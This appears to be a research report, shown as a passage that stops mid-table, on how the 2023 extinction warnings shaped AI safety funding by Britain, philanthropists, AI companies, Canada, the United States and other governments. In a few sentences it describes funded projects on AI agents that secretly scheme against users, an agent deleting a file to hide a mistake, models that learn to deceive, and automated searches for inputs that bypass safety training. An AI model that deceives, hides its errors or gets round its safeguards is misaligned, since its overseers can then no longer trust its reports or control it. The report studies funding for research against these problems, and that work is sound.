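ChatGPT explains why the taskforce was created, since ministers named ChatGPT in March, but not why its purpose changed. ChatGPT was already five months old when the government decided to spend £100 million on capability and public services. The prospect of stronger models better explains the change. Clifford told MPs that GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train and that he expected models in 2024 to cost between 10 and 100 times as much. Nobody, including their makers, could say in advance what those models would be able to do. Ministers could have found this alarming without hearing from any famous scientists.

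The strongest rival explanation is the influence of the company heads, because Sunak credits them. Their influence is hard to separate from that of the researchers' warnings, since all three signed the extinction statement. Sunak's phrase "the very pioneers of AI" could mean Hinton and Bengio, the executives, or both, and in October he cited warnings from "the biggest developers".

Advisers certainly shaped the policy, but it is less clear that they started the change. TIME credited Clifford in 2024 with helping to design, in the spring of 2023, a taskforce to lead safety research. But soon after Clifford's appointment, Sifted described his task as advising on how foundation models could support the British economy. TIME may have attributed the taskforce's later purpose to the earlier plan. Hogarth was appointed six days after Sunak's speech, so his appointment looks more like a result of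 the change than its cause, unless he was already advising Downing Street privately. Officials may have mattered as much. Hogarth gave particular credit to Nitarshan Rajkumar, the department's one frontier AI researcher, who had joined in April and, Hogarth said, had "materially influenced" its efforts to invest in safety.

Sunak also wanted Britain to lead internationally, and in June he said he hoped to make it the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. Clifford recalled in ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford* that Sunak thought there was limited time to act and that Britain was small and nimble enough to do so. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, told ITPro Today that Sunak had picked existential risk to avoid duplicating the G7's work.

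The fund's size would also have been a good reason to turn it towards safety, even for a prime minister who thought extinction very unlikely, as Sunak did. On Clifford's figures, training a single leading model in 2024 would cost between $600 million and $6 billion, far more than the taskforce's £100 million (about $127 million). Governments had spent so little on safety, however, that the same sum was enough for Sunak to claim first place in the world.

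The warnings probably made that choice more attractive and easier to defend. Sunak was not a long-standing supporter of safety research, and he named the warnings as a reason. The fund's official purpose also changed between 24 May and 12 June, the same 19 days in which the extinction statement appeared. But the private meeting took place at the start of that period, so the dates cannot show whether the meeting or the statement mattered more. Without the public warnings, Sunak might still have set up a team to test AI models, though perhaps later or with only part of the £100 million.

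### How much of the money was new

The £100 million in Sunak's June speech was the same £100 million announced on 24 April, and Hogarth's appointment added nothing to it. The evidence therefore supports counting it as redirected money. Total spending may have risen if the government later paid for the abandoned uses from another budget, but it did not promise to do so in the June release.

Safety research gained less than the full £100 million from the change. Some of the money might have gone to safety anyway under the April plan, as Donelan had promised, and AISI's work on bias and misinformation is not research on preventing severe harm. The government also had not spent it all by October, when Sunak said it had "already invested" the money. Mian explained two weeks later that the £100 million covered that financial year and the next, or about £50 million a year.

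Sunak made one new commitment at the institute's launch, promising to invest in AI safety for the rest of the decade. Mian told MPs that the government would keep funding AISI at the same level throughout that period, which would mean roughly another £50 million a year from April 2025. Sunak's promise came after both the extinction statement and the meeting with the company heads. But he lost the general election in the summer of 2024, which left the decision about that money to a Labour government.

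## New funds from philanthropists and AI companies, June 2023 to December 2024

Private funding for AI safety research grew modestly in the eighteen months after the extinction statement, though estimates of the amount differ. By McAleese's count of published grants, three established funders together gave about $80 million in 2023 and $81 million in 2024. The totals rise to about $83 million and $109 million if McAleese's figures for the Survival and Flourishing Fund are replaced with the fund's own, but some of that money went to causes other than AI. AI companies and private donors also set up new funds, most of them small. Ten large foundations announced over $200 million, but mainly to address harm AI was already causing.

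| Funder | What the figure covers | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | AI safety, McAleese's count | $46 million | $63.6 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | AI safety, McAleese's count | $30 million | $13.2 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | All causes, the fund's own chart as reported by Manifund | $33 million | $41 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | AI safety, McAleese's count | $4.3 million | $4 million |

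The totals count a little money twice, since Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund $3.1 million in 2023.

### Open Philanthropy's slow expansion

Open Philanthropy gave $46 million for AI safety in 2023, slightly below its earlier average of roughly $50 million a year. Its 2024 total was 38% higher than in 2023. Because its average safety grant is $1.67 million, only ten or eleven more grants of that size could account for the whole increase.

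Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2024), wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that its grants to confront catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI, hadn't "increased much yet". In 2023 it mostly expanded its staff. Between 2019 and 2022 these grants had grown more than sevenfold while the number of programme staff only doubled, so when public interest in AI grew rapidly, Open Philanthropy had too few people to pursue all the new opportunities. The warnings may therefore have had some of their effect later, once the new staff had started making grants.

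Open Philanthropy aimed to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it could find good enough projects. But it had begun the review behind this decision at the end of 2022, and by early 2023 it had already lifted a pause on new commitments in this area.

FTX's collapse was a major factor in that review. Open Philanthropy had expected the FTX Future Fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars, and without it, expected funding for work on catastrophic risks fell by more than half. By default, Open Philanthropy assumes that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a field's funding, so the next dollar does twice as much good if the field expects $10 billion instead of $20 billion. On this reasoning, the collapse was a strong argument for larger safety grants even without Hinton's warnings.

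Berger found the effect of public interest in AI harder to judge. The subject was no longer neglected in the news, but other philanthropists still gave little. New laws, summits and government safety institutes made progress look more achievable, and rapid advances in AI had persuaded him that its effects would be larger than he had thought. The warnings may have helped indirectly by prompting governments to act. But Berger mentioned the extinction statement mainly as an achievement of Open Philanthropy's earlier grants to the Center for AI Safety.

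A year later he was less satisfied. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, reported that Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024 and called this rate of spending "too slow". It had struggled to hire senior people, and a search for an outside expert to lead the work had failed. The results of its past technical grants had also disappointed it, and he thought it had been slow to see that more capable models were making such research more useful. (McAleese's higher figure for the year includes some policy organisations.)

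About $25 million of Open Philanthropy's technical spending in 2024 went to tests of what AI agents can do, some of which measure whether they could help with cyberattacks or with creating a pandemic. Open Philanthropy invited proposals for such tests in 2023, citing the "onslaught of new AI models". The $25 million is more than the entire rise in McAleese's count from 2023 to 2024, so Open Philanthropy's growth in spending in these months looks more like a response to new models than to scientists' warnings.

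### Two counts of the same fund

McAleese's figures show the Survival and Flourishing Fund's safety grants falling by more than half in 2024, while the fund's own chart shows its total giving rising by about a quarter. The two differ because McAleese counted only one of the fund's three sets of grants for that year. The fund's published list of grants for its main 2024 round adds up to $19.86 million, which matches McAleese's total for all causes. A committee that recommends grants outside the main rounds approved another $16.6 million, and a special round for safety controls built into AI chips came to $4.1 million. The three sets total about $41 million, as on the chart.

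The grants that McAleese missed include several large ones for AI safety, such as $4 million for a safety programme at Mila, Bengio's institute, and $1 million each for the Center for AI Safety and its lobbying arm. But they also include $1 million for the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. The true figure for AI safety is between $13.2 million and $41 million, probably well above the lower end.

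In the same list, the fund's two rounds for 2022 total about $18 million and its two rounds for 2023 about $31 million. Most of the growth came in the first half of 2023, when the round totaled $20 million. The second-half round totaled $11 million, compared with $9.5 million a year earlier. If the warnings had caused the increase, the later round should have been larger. However, the list doesn't give the dates of individual decisions, so some grants in the earlier round may still have followed Hinton's resignation.

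Tallinn, who pays for most of these grants, gave more overall than the fund's totals show. *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* reports that he gave $44 million in 2023, double the $22 million in his overview for 2021. His 2020 pledge, which is tied to the price of ether, required only $23.8 million in 2023, so it can't explain the increase. In 2024, the pledge required $42 million, about four-fifths of the $51 million he reported in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025), because ether never fell below $2,100 that year.

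The jump in Tallinn's giving in 2023 is the best sign in these accounts that an established donor gave more in the year of the warnings. But the figure covers all causes, and may include money given in earlier years. In his overview for 2021, Tallinn mentioned a substantial charitable project that he had left out of that year's total and might report later.

### Three new funds

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) started in September 2023. It pools money from several donors and tries to fund urgent work quickly. JueYan Zhang, who had worked in finance, runs it almost alone. According to *JueYan Zhang*, a profile on the website of Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation, the fund had raised more than $10 million and paid out more than $7 million. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* lists later totals of over $30 million raised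 and more than 150 grants.

AISTOF aims to make catastrophes from advanced AI less likely and less severe, which is close to the aim of the extinction statement. It says it works fast because of the "rapidly changing landscape" and doesn't mention the scientists. Manifund doesn't name the fund's donors, so it is unclear whether any of them were new. Zhang, at least, already had ties to existing funders, as he also helps decide on grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

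On 25 October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for independent researchers. The money came from the four companies, Eric Schmidt, Jaan Tallinn and two foundations. The fund was mainly for evaluations and red teaming, in which researchers probe a model for dangerous abilities.

Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* gives two reasons for the fund. AI was improving so fast that new academic research on safety was needed, and the companies had promised the White House earlier that year to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems. The announcement doesn't cite the researchers' warnings. The warnings could still have influenced the decision, since the heads of three leading AI companies had signed the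 extinction statement, but the promise to the White House is the more direct explanation.

The sum was tiny beside the third of AI research budgets that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked companies for that same month. Had the four companies supplied the whole $10 million in equal parts, each would have paid $2.5 million, in a year when Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI. (The companies also employed safety researchers of their own, whom the fund did not pay.)

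The fund was also slow to distribute money. It began its first round of grants in April 2024, and McAleese counts only $3 million from it for that year. It invited proposals for a second round late in 2024, but the Meridian Institute, which ran the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* appeared in December 2025, more than two years after the fund's launch. It lists 11 projects that shared over $5 million, including one on detecting AI agents that secretly scheme against their users and several on biological weapons. More than 100 applicants had competed for the grants. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the remaining money is limited to narrow projects on urgent problems, and Manifund judges that the fund is winding down.

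OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, announced on 14 December 2023, were quicker. OpenAI promised a decision within four weeks of the deadline and, by McAleese's count, gave out $9.9 million in 2024. The programme offered $10 million for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI wanted to attract newcomers to the field. Laboratories, non-profits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students for a $150,000 fellowship. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* justifies the programme by the company's own forecast that superintelligence could arrive within ten years, and that the usual way of training models to behave, which relies on people judging their answers, might then fail.

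OpenAI launched the grants "in partnership with Eric Schmidt" but did not say how much he paid. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half of the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation. Nobody seems to have confirmed this. If so, OpenAI contributed at most $5 million.

Together, the AI Safety Fund and the Fast Grants made up about 12% of the $111 million in AI safety funding that McAleese counted for 2024. Schmidt and Tallinn, who had both been funding AI research before the warnings, supplied part of that money. The combined total was also well below the $32 million that the FTX Future Fund had given before it collapsed.

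### The foundations' $200 million

On 1 November 2023, as the British summit opened, US Vice-President Kamala Harris announced that ten foundations would work together on AI. They were Open Society Foundations, Omidyar Network, Democracy Fund, Wallace Global Fund, and the Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Mozilla, Kapor and Heising-Simons foundations. Most of them are well known for work on democracy, civil rights or social justice.

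Accounts differ on whether the $200 million was new money. The joint text in the MacArthur Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest* describes the foundations as "collectively contributing more than $200 million". Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Joins Philanthropic Coalition Vice President Harris to Support Public Interest AI* (2023) says the coalition will invest $200 million, and Devex's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* also reports the money as still to come. But Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* says the ten already "have $200 million invested in this field", and the joint text describes the projects as "ongoing work". The foundations had therefore probably committed some of the money, perhaps most of it, before Harris spoke. Without a breakdown by year,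 it is unsafe to count any particular part as new.

The foundations chose five areas to fund: democracy and rights, useful innovation, workers, the accountability of AI companies, and international rules. Little of this would count as funding for safety research. Laleh Ispahani of Open Society Foundations cited the harms of deepfake videos and of racially biased scores that keep people in prison. Her examples of future harm were job losses and economic upheaval, not extinction. The joint text mentions "interpretability", a familiar term in alignment research, but alongside efforts to hold companies responsible for racial and economic bias.

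The ten foundations behind the pledge had heard the scientists' warnings in 2023 and had the money to act on them, but they mostly funded problems they already worked on. Packard was the exception, since it also paid into the Frontier Model Forum's fund. Six of the ten later joined Humanity AI, a coalition that has promised $500 million over five years to give civil society more say over AI, according to *Ten Foundations Pledge $500M to Shape AI Around People, Not Profit* (Almeida, 2026).

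### Do the two causes compete for money?

Critics of Sunak's summit complained that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and the same complaint applies to donors. If a foundation with a fixed budget pays for tests of whether a chatbot can help build a weapon, it has less money for challenging a biased welfare algorithm. Even if no foundation cuts a grant, the warnings could do damage if donors new to the subject conclude that extinction is the only AI problem worth funding.

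The usual reply, which is partly right, is that both kinds of funding can grow because they come largely from different people. Most of the safety money in 2023 and 2024 came from Moskovitz and Tallinn, who had chosen to focus on catastrophic risk years earlier and would probably not have spent the money on addressing biased algorithms instead. Some funders support both causes. In 2024 Tallinn gave $75,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund to FAccT, the leading academic conference on fairness in computing. Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest* mentions steering AI away from "both current and extreme harms".

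The $200 million supports this reply less strongly than it appears to. It exceeds McAleese's total for AI safety in 2024, so work on present harms was hardly short of money, but if much of the $200 million was not new, it doesn't show that funding for this work grew. Even growth would not settle the matter, because funding might have grown faster without the warnings. A foundation that dropped its work on discrimination to work on extinction risk would be evidence of diversion, but none of the ten announced such a change.

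Open Philanthropy had to choose between helping people now and preventing a catastrophe later. While planning to double its spending on catastrophic risks, it cut its donations to the charities that GiveWell recommends to $100 million a year, their level in 2020. Berger attributed the cut to the fall in Open Philanthropy's assets and to GiveWell's success in finding other donors. He also acknowledged that the new prominence of AI was among the things that had led Open Philanthropy to revisit its priorities. If the warnings contributed to the cut, they took money from people at risk of malaria and other diseases in poor countries, not from work on AI's present harms.

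## Government programmes in Canada, the United States and elsewhere, 2023 to 2026

Canada, home to both Hinton and Bengio, promised C$50 million for a national AI safety institute in April 2024 and another C$50 million in June 2026. Each sum was about 2% of the AI spending announced with it. By March 2026 the institute's main research programme had announced about C$4.4 million in project awards, roughly two-thirds of it for subjects such as disinformation and biased models. The US government's AI safety institute started with about $10 million, and the Trump administration later shifted its focus to security and technical standards. A newer American programme, AI Forge, covers some of the research that the signatories of the 2023 warnings wanted governments to fund, but its purpose is national security.

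### Canada's C$50 million

Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, announced the Canadian AI Safety Institute in Montreal on 7 April 2024, as part of a C$2.4 billion AI package in that month's budget. The Prime Minister's Office published a breakdown of the package in a news release.

| Measure | C$ million | Share of package |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for researchers and companies | 2,000 | 83% |
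| AI start-ups and wider use of AI, through regional agencies | 200 | 8% |
| Help for small and medium-sized businesses | 100 | 4% |
| Training for workers whose jobs AI may disrupt | 50 | 2% |
| AI safety institute | 50 | 2% |
| Office to enforce a proposed AI law | 5.1 | 0.2% |

The transcript in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Securing Canada’s AI advantage* shows that Trudeau spoke mostly about jobs and productivity and discussed safety last. He acknowledged "many fears" about AI around the world without saying whose they were. The release mentions Hinton and Bengio only as the "Godfathers of AI" whose research had made Canada a leader in the field.

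Bengio warned the audience in Montreal that many researchers were "very worried about the trajectory that AI is taking", and said the new institute put Canada on the right side of history, according to Bloomberg News' *Trudeau unveils $2.4 billion package for Canada's AI sector* (2024).

Canada's ordinary spending on AI research is a fairer comparison for the institute's budget than the whole C$2.4 billion package, most of which was for computers. The three federal research granting agencies had awarded C$936.8 million for AI-related research since 2017–18, or about C$134 million a year if spread over seven years. A third of that, the share that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues had asked public funders to spend on safety, would be about C$45 million a year. The institute's budget was C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year. Some of the agencies' grants may also have gone to safety,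 but those grants would have had to total about C$35 million a year to make up the difference.

### Why ministers wanted an institute

Hemmadi (2024), in *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute*, traced the idea for the institute to the Bletchley summit of November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced theirs. François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, first showed interest in creating one in an interview there. The budget included money for it five months later. In May 2024 Canada and ten other governments agreed that their institutes would work together, so a country without one risked being left out.

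Champagne launched the institute on 12 November 2024, with Bengio present. In the Government of Canada's release, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), ministers cited rapid advances in AI and their commitments at Bletchley as reasons for the launch. They also cited unnamed experts about the use of AI for disinformation, cyberattacks and election interference, but not about extinction. In the same release, Bengio called substantial investment in safety research "essential" and asked for robust safety guarantees for the most advanced models.

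Champagne's argument was mainly economic. He told Hemmadi that people had to feel AI was safe before they would use it, and that wider use would raise productivity. His successor's officials made the same case a year later in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), which briefed the minister on how to explain the institute in parliament. The note suggested that he mention scientific understanding of the risks and public trust. Its background section cites the summits at Bletchley and Seoul, including the concern raised there about biological weapons.

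None of these reasons refers directly to the 2023 warnings, but the warnings could have influenced Ottawa in two ways. One is through Bengio, who was advising the Canadian government by the time of the launch and had publicly argued for this kind of spending. The other is through the British government. Sunak had cited the warnings when he explained his own policy, and his summit gave Champagne a model to copy and a commitment to honour. The evidence for the British influence is stronger, because Champagne's interest dates from the summit.

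The Canadian government had already introduced a bill to regulate AI in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and published a voluntary code for generative AI in September 2023, two months before Bletchley. It might well have paid for some research on AI risks without Bletchley, but it probably would not have created a separate institute so soon. Unlike Britain's £100 million, the C$50 million was a new budget item, so it counts as new rather than redirected public money.

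Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act failed in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended parliament. The Canadian AI Safety Institute survived, but it has no power to regulate. Like Rishi Sunak's government in Britain, Trudeau's found it easier to fund AI research than to pass a law on AI.

### Starting with present risks

The institute has two streams of research. The larger goes through CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a charity that already ran much of the national AI strategy. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada records an agreement to pay CIFAR C$27 million between 8 November 2024 and 31 March 2029, or about C$6 million a year. That leaves C$23 million of the original budget for the institute's own office and for the second stream, which consists of projects that the government chooses and the National Research Council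 carries out. By the time of the briefing note, the institute had started 13 such projects, on subjects such as deepfake detection, robot safety and the risks of autonomous AI agents.

Bengio clearly influenced CIFAR's agenda. *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024) named the international scientific report he was leading for the British government as the initial roadmap for CIFAR's programme. When the full version came out in January 2025, *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech’s risks* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that the programme would try to answer some of the report's questions.

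But the report covers risks from biased decisions to AI agents acting on their own, and CIFAR had to choose where to start. According to *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025), its programme would begin with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, misinformation, discrimination and the loss of privacy, and leave the possible threat to humanity's survival for later. Elissa Strome, who directs the national AI strategy at CIFAR, had told Hemmadi at the launch that bias and disinformation were urgent but that the institute "can't ignore" existential risks.

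The programme's directors, Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, defended this approach by arguing that people will not adopt AI they consider unsafe. There is also a scientific case for it, since researchers can already check whether a deepfake detector works but can't yet test a safeguard on a system more intelligent than its makers. Papernot wanted to fund ways to train models to be robust and interpretable, to test whether they are, and to monitor them in use, all of which should also help against more serious dangers.

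Companies already have a commercial reason to fix the problems that their customers notice. Melika Carroll of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Hemmadi that start-ups would be more willing to submit products for testing if the tests covered what customers care about, such as privacy, security and bias. Few customers ask their supplier to guard against human extinction, so the market is least likely to pay for that work, which is a reason to spend public money on it first.

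### What the Canadian grants paid for

CIFAR expected to fund up to six projects with Catalyst Grants, its smaller type of grant, but chose ten. Each project received C$100,000 for one year and could support up to two postdoctoral researchers. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) lists the projects.

Bengio received one of the ten grants. His project would train AI to explain what people say by looking for the hidden reasons behind it, and then to judge how accurate those explanations are. It uses generative flow networks, which sample many possible explanations and favour those that fit best, whereas ordinary training tends to settle on one. Bengio hoped to turn this into a guardrail that monitors AI agents. It might, for example, stop an agent whose most plausible reason for deleting a file is to hide a mistake.

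Three other projects were also close to the concerns in the 2023 warnings. Gillian Hadfield would use debates between AI agents to improve their reasoning about human norms. Gauthier Gidel would automate the search for inputs that bypass language models' safety training, and Sheila McIlraith would turn documents such as training manuals into formal rules for AI agents to follow. The remaining six had more immediate aims. One team was building a tool to detect foreign interference in politics, and another was designing safety equipment for automated chemistry laboratories, including a recorder like an aeroplane's black box.

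CIFAR's larger grants, called Solution Networks, offer up to C$700,000 over two or three years. The first two, in November 2025, were for dealing with AI-generated evidence in courts and for reducing models' bias against minority dialects. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) put the total for 2025 at C$2.4 million for 12 projects. Ten Catalyst grants account for C$1 million of this. The remaining C$1.4 million equals the maximum for two Solution Networks, so they probably received more than half of that year's money.

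| Awards through CIFAR | Projects | Amount | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Catalyst grants, June 2025 | 10 | C$1 million | Misinformation, trustworthy models, safety in use |
| Solution Networks, November 2025 | 2 | About C$1.4 million | False evidence in courts, dialect bias |
| Alignment grants, February 2026 | 4 | C$1 million | Keeping advanced AI under human control |
| Second Catalyst grants, March 2026 | 8 | Just over C$1 million | Social sciences and humanities |

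The four alignment grants are the closest Canada has come to funding research on the risks that researchers warned about in 2023. They are part of the Alignment Project, an international fund led by Britain's AISI. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes one project that would use game theory to prove limits on how groups of AI agents can misbehave. Another would test whether further training can reliably correct a model that has learned to deceive or to exploit its instructions. A third would estimate the chance of failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a model did something catastrophic once in ten million conversations, a laboratory that ran a million tests would probably miss it.

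Each team receives C$165,000 for one year, and CIFAR may extend the grants for a second year. The first year therefore costs C$660,000 of the C$1 million, and some of the rest may depend on whether CIFAR extends the grants.

By contrast, the eight new CIFAR Catalyst projects listed a month later in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) all approach AI through the social sciences and humanities. They include a study of whether repeated conversations with a chatbot change voters' opinions, a model for Indigenous communities to oversee AI, and research on whether a chatbot's apparent sympathy leads patients to trust it too much. One team plans to use voting theory to let communities influence how models behave.

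These awards total about C$4.4 million for 24 projects. Judging by their descriptions, the four alignment grants and the four first-round Catalyst projects closest to them fit the narrower definition of safety research funding, and they account for C$1.4 million, or about a third of the total. This division is debatable, because better tests and more interpretable models also help with ordinary failures, and some of the other projects may produce methods that apply to more advanced systems.

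CIFAR also spends more on safety than the C$4.4 million, because some of its C$27 million subsidises safety staff at Canada's three national AI institutes. Mila, for example, has a studio working on safeguards for companion chatbots, and the Vector Institute in Toronto tested 11 leading models for reliability. Still, the sums are small for the country that trained so many of the field's leaders. Régis told Lowey that the gap between publicly funded safety research and what companies spend on developing AI was "certainly a challenge", with no easy solution.

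### The second C$50 million

Mark Carney, Trudeau's successor, published a new national AI strategy on 4 June 2026. It promises C$50 million to expand the Canadian institute's work tracking new risks, doing technical research and publishing evaluations of AI models, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. This doubled the money promised to the institute, but its share of the government's spending on the strategy was again about 2%, based on the C$2.3 billion total in *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (Riehl, 2026). Carney promised another C$700 million to help companies and researchers pay for computing. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that C$130 million went to turning AI research into products, more than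 twice the new money for the institute.

Carney wanted the share of businesses using AI to rise from about 12% to 60% by 2034. The release from the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) lists the institute under the heading of building trust. The strategy acknowledges that public fear is an obstacle, citing a survey in which half of Canadians regarded AI as a threat to humanity.

That figure suggests another way the warnings may have mattered. Hinton and Bengio are famous in Canada, and if they helped make the public afraid of AI, they also gave a government that wants people to use AI a reason to spend on reassurance. The survey can't separate their influence from that of films, deepfakes or fear of losing a job. But money spent to reassure the public would naturally go to visible problems such as fake videos, and much of the government's money did.

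### The American safety institute and its new purpose

The United States also announced a safety institute at NIST, its standards agency, during the Bletchley summit. President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days earlier. Congress then allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the institute in 2024. Britain was spending about £50 million a year on AISI, roughly six times as much, although most of the companies whose models needed testing were American. The $10 million was mainly for the institute's own staff and tests, not grants to outside researchers. In August 2024 the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to assess their models.

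The timing is consistent with the warnings having had an effect, and the American and Canadian institutes both originated at Bletchley. But national security was already part of the American approach. Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require companies to report on their most powerful models.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. At the Paris summit the next month, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration, which called for AI to be inclusive, ethical and safe. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre was to help American companies with voluntary standards, test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and look for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems.

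Some of this was a smaller change than the new name suggests, because the old institute had also tested for cyber and biological risks. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is research on preventing severe harm, whether officials call it safety or security. By that definition, the US centre's narrower work may count more fully as such research than much of what Canada funded as safety. The stated reason for the work changed most, and with it the chance that the centre would study how humanity might lose control of AI.

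### AI Forge

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also proposed a research programme on "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, quotes this passage as the origin of AI Forge. It runs AI Forge with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and in close collaboration with the US centre. In January 2026 the agencies discussed possible research at a workshop with eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from across the Pentagon. They published their research challenges on 1 June.

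Control means keeping a system within the limits its operators set, and adversarial robustness means making it work correctly even when someone tries to fool it. A drone that mistakes a painted pattern for a tank lacks adversarial robustness.

AI Forge overlaps considerably with the requests of 2023. The three fields in the Future of Life Institute's April brief were robustness, interpretability and alignment. AI Forge names the first two and also includes control, which is closely related to alignment.

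The reasons given for DARPA's AI Forge programme were very different from those in the researchers' warnings. On the *AI Forge* programme page (2026), DARPA argued that companies neglect many of the AI problems most important to national security because the solutions have no immediate commercial use. It also hypothesised that shared basic research will speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. Erwin Gianchandani of NSF said he expected the programme to "propel advancements in AI capabilities" for national security. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues had instead called for safety spending to catch up with capabilities.

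Whether AI Forge counts as safety research funding therefore depends on whether research is classified by its subject or its purpose. A method for detecting that a model is following a hidden goal would be useful to people worried about extinction, whoever paid for it. But a method that makes a targeting system reliable enough to use in battle protects its operators and could also lead to more AI in weapons. NSF's *AI Forge* page includes both kinds of aim, calling for systems that are understandable to their operators and "secure in contested environments".

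The agencies planned for a non-profit to run the programme's forum and for it to open in summer 2026. Granted AI, a company that helps researchers apply for grants, reported that individual awards would range from about $750,000 to $3 million, for university projects of up to a year. This range doesn't determine the number of awards, so it is too early to treat any total as a commitment. Ten awards a year at $1.5 million each, for example, would cost $15 million, about 40% more than NSF awarded in the first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, its 2023 programme with Open Philanthropy, and more than three times everything CIFAR had announced for safety projects by March 2026.

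### Security, China or the warnings?

National security explains AI Forge better than the researchers' warnings do. The administration proposed it more than two years after the extinction statement, and the agencies justified it by the needs of the armed forces and intelligence services. An army that plans to rely on AI needs to know when it will fail, whether or not researchers warn of extinction. DARPA was also funding such research long before 2023, with a programme on explainable AI that began in 2017 and another on defending models against deception that began a few years later.

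Competition with China is a more general cause. The Action Plan, whose title includes "Winning the Race", asked the US centre to study Chinese models for signs of censorship and Communist Party influence. This rivalry helps explain why the administration wanted to adopt AI quickly and why it kept a body that can examine foreign systems. It explains the choice of interpretability less well, since a government concerned only with speed could have spent the money on computers. The Action Plan gave a more practical reason for that choice, saying that nobody can reliably predict what today's models will do, which makes them hard to use where lives are at stake.

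The warnings may still have had some influence on what the researchers will study. Much recent work on interpretability and control comes from people who fear that advanced AI could escape human oversight, and the agencies consulted the companies where many of these people work. If so, the Pentagon funded, for its own reasons, ideas that the signatories of the 2023 warnings and their colleagues helped to supply.

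Comparing the two countries also shows how fragile the political case for safety was. Canada's institute kept its purpose and gained money under a new prime minister from the same party. In the United States, a new administration from the other party removed the word "safety" from the institute's name within five months, but continued the work that could be defended as national security.

### Other governments

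By late 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had ten members, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. The members test models together, including in languages such as Cantonese and Telugu. Most of the other institutes' funding pays for staff, tests and guidance, so adding it to research grants would overstate how much independent research governments support.

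Japan opened its AI safety institute in February 2024 inside an existing agency for information technology, mainly to write guidance and coordinate testing. South Korea opened one in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics research institute. The Korean institute employs its own researchers, so even its research spending is an operating cost rather than a grant.

Singapore is the clearest case of funding that came before the warnings. In May 2024 the government made its Digital Trust Centre the country's AI safety institute. It had founded the centre at a university in 2022 with S$50 million for research in a broad field that includes ways to share data without exposing private information. The government announced that funding months before ChatGPT appeared, so the warnings can't have caused it, though they may have contributed to the centre's new role.

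The European Union's AI Office, which opened in 2024, instead supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021. Spending on the office's staff is a cost of enforcing that law. The EU funds research mainly through Horizon Europe, its general research programme, where work on catastrophic risks is hard to separate from work on trustworthy AI in hospitals or factories.

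Australia joined the network before it had its own institute. The government promised one only in November 2025, two years after the Bletchley summit, with A$29.9 million to set it up and run it. All of that money counts as running costs unless the institute passes some of it on to outside researchers.

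## British research grants, 2024 to 2026

AISI spends most of its budget on its own staff and on testing models, but between 2024 and 2026 it also ran three grant programmes for outside researchers. Together they offered about £36 million, some of it from companies, foundations and other governments. Even on generous assumptions, AISI spent at most about a sixth of its own budget for those years on these grants. A different public agency runs a larger programme, the £59 million Safeguarded AI.

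| AISI programme | Opened | Money | Largest award | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
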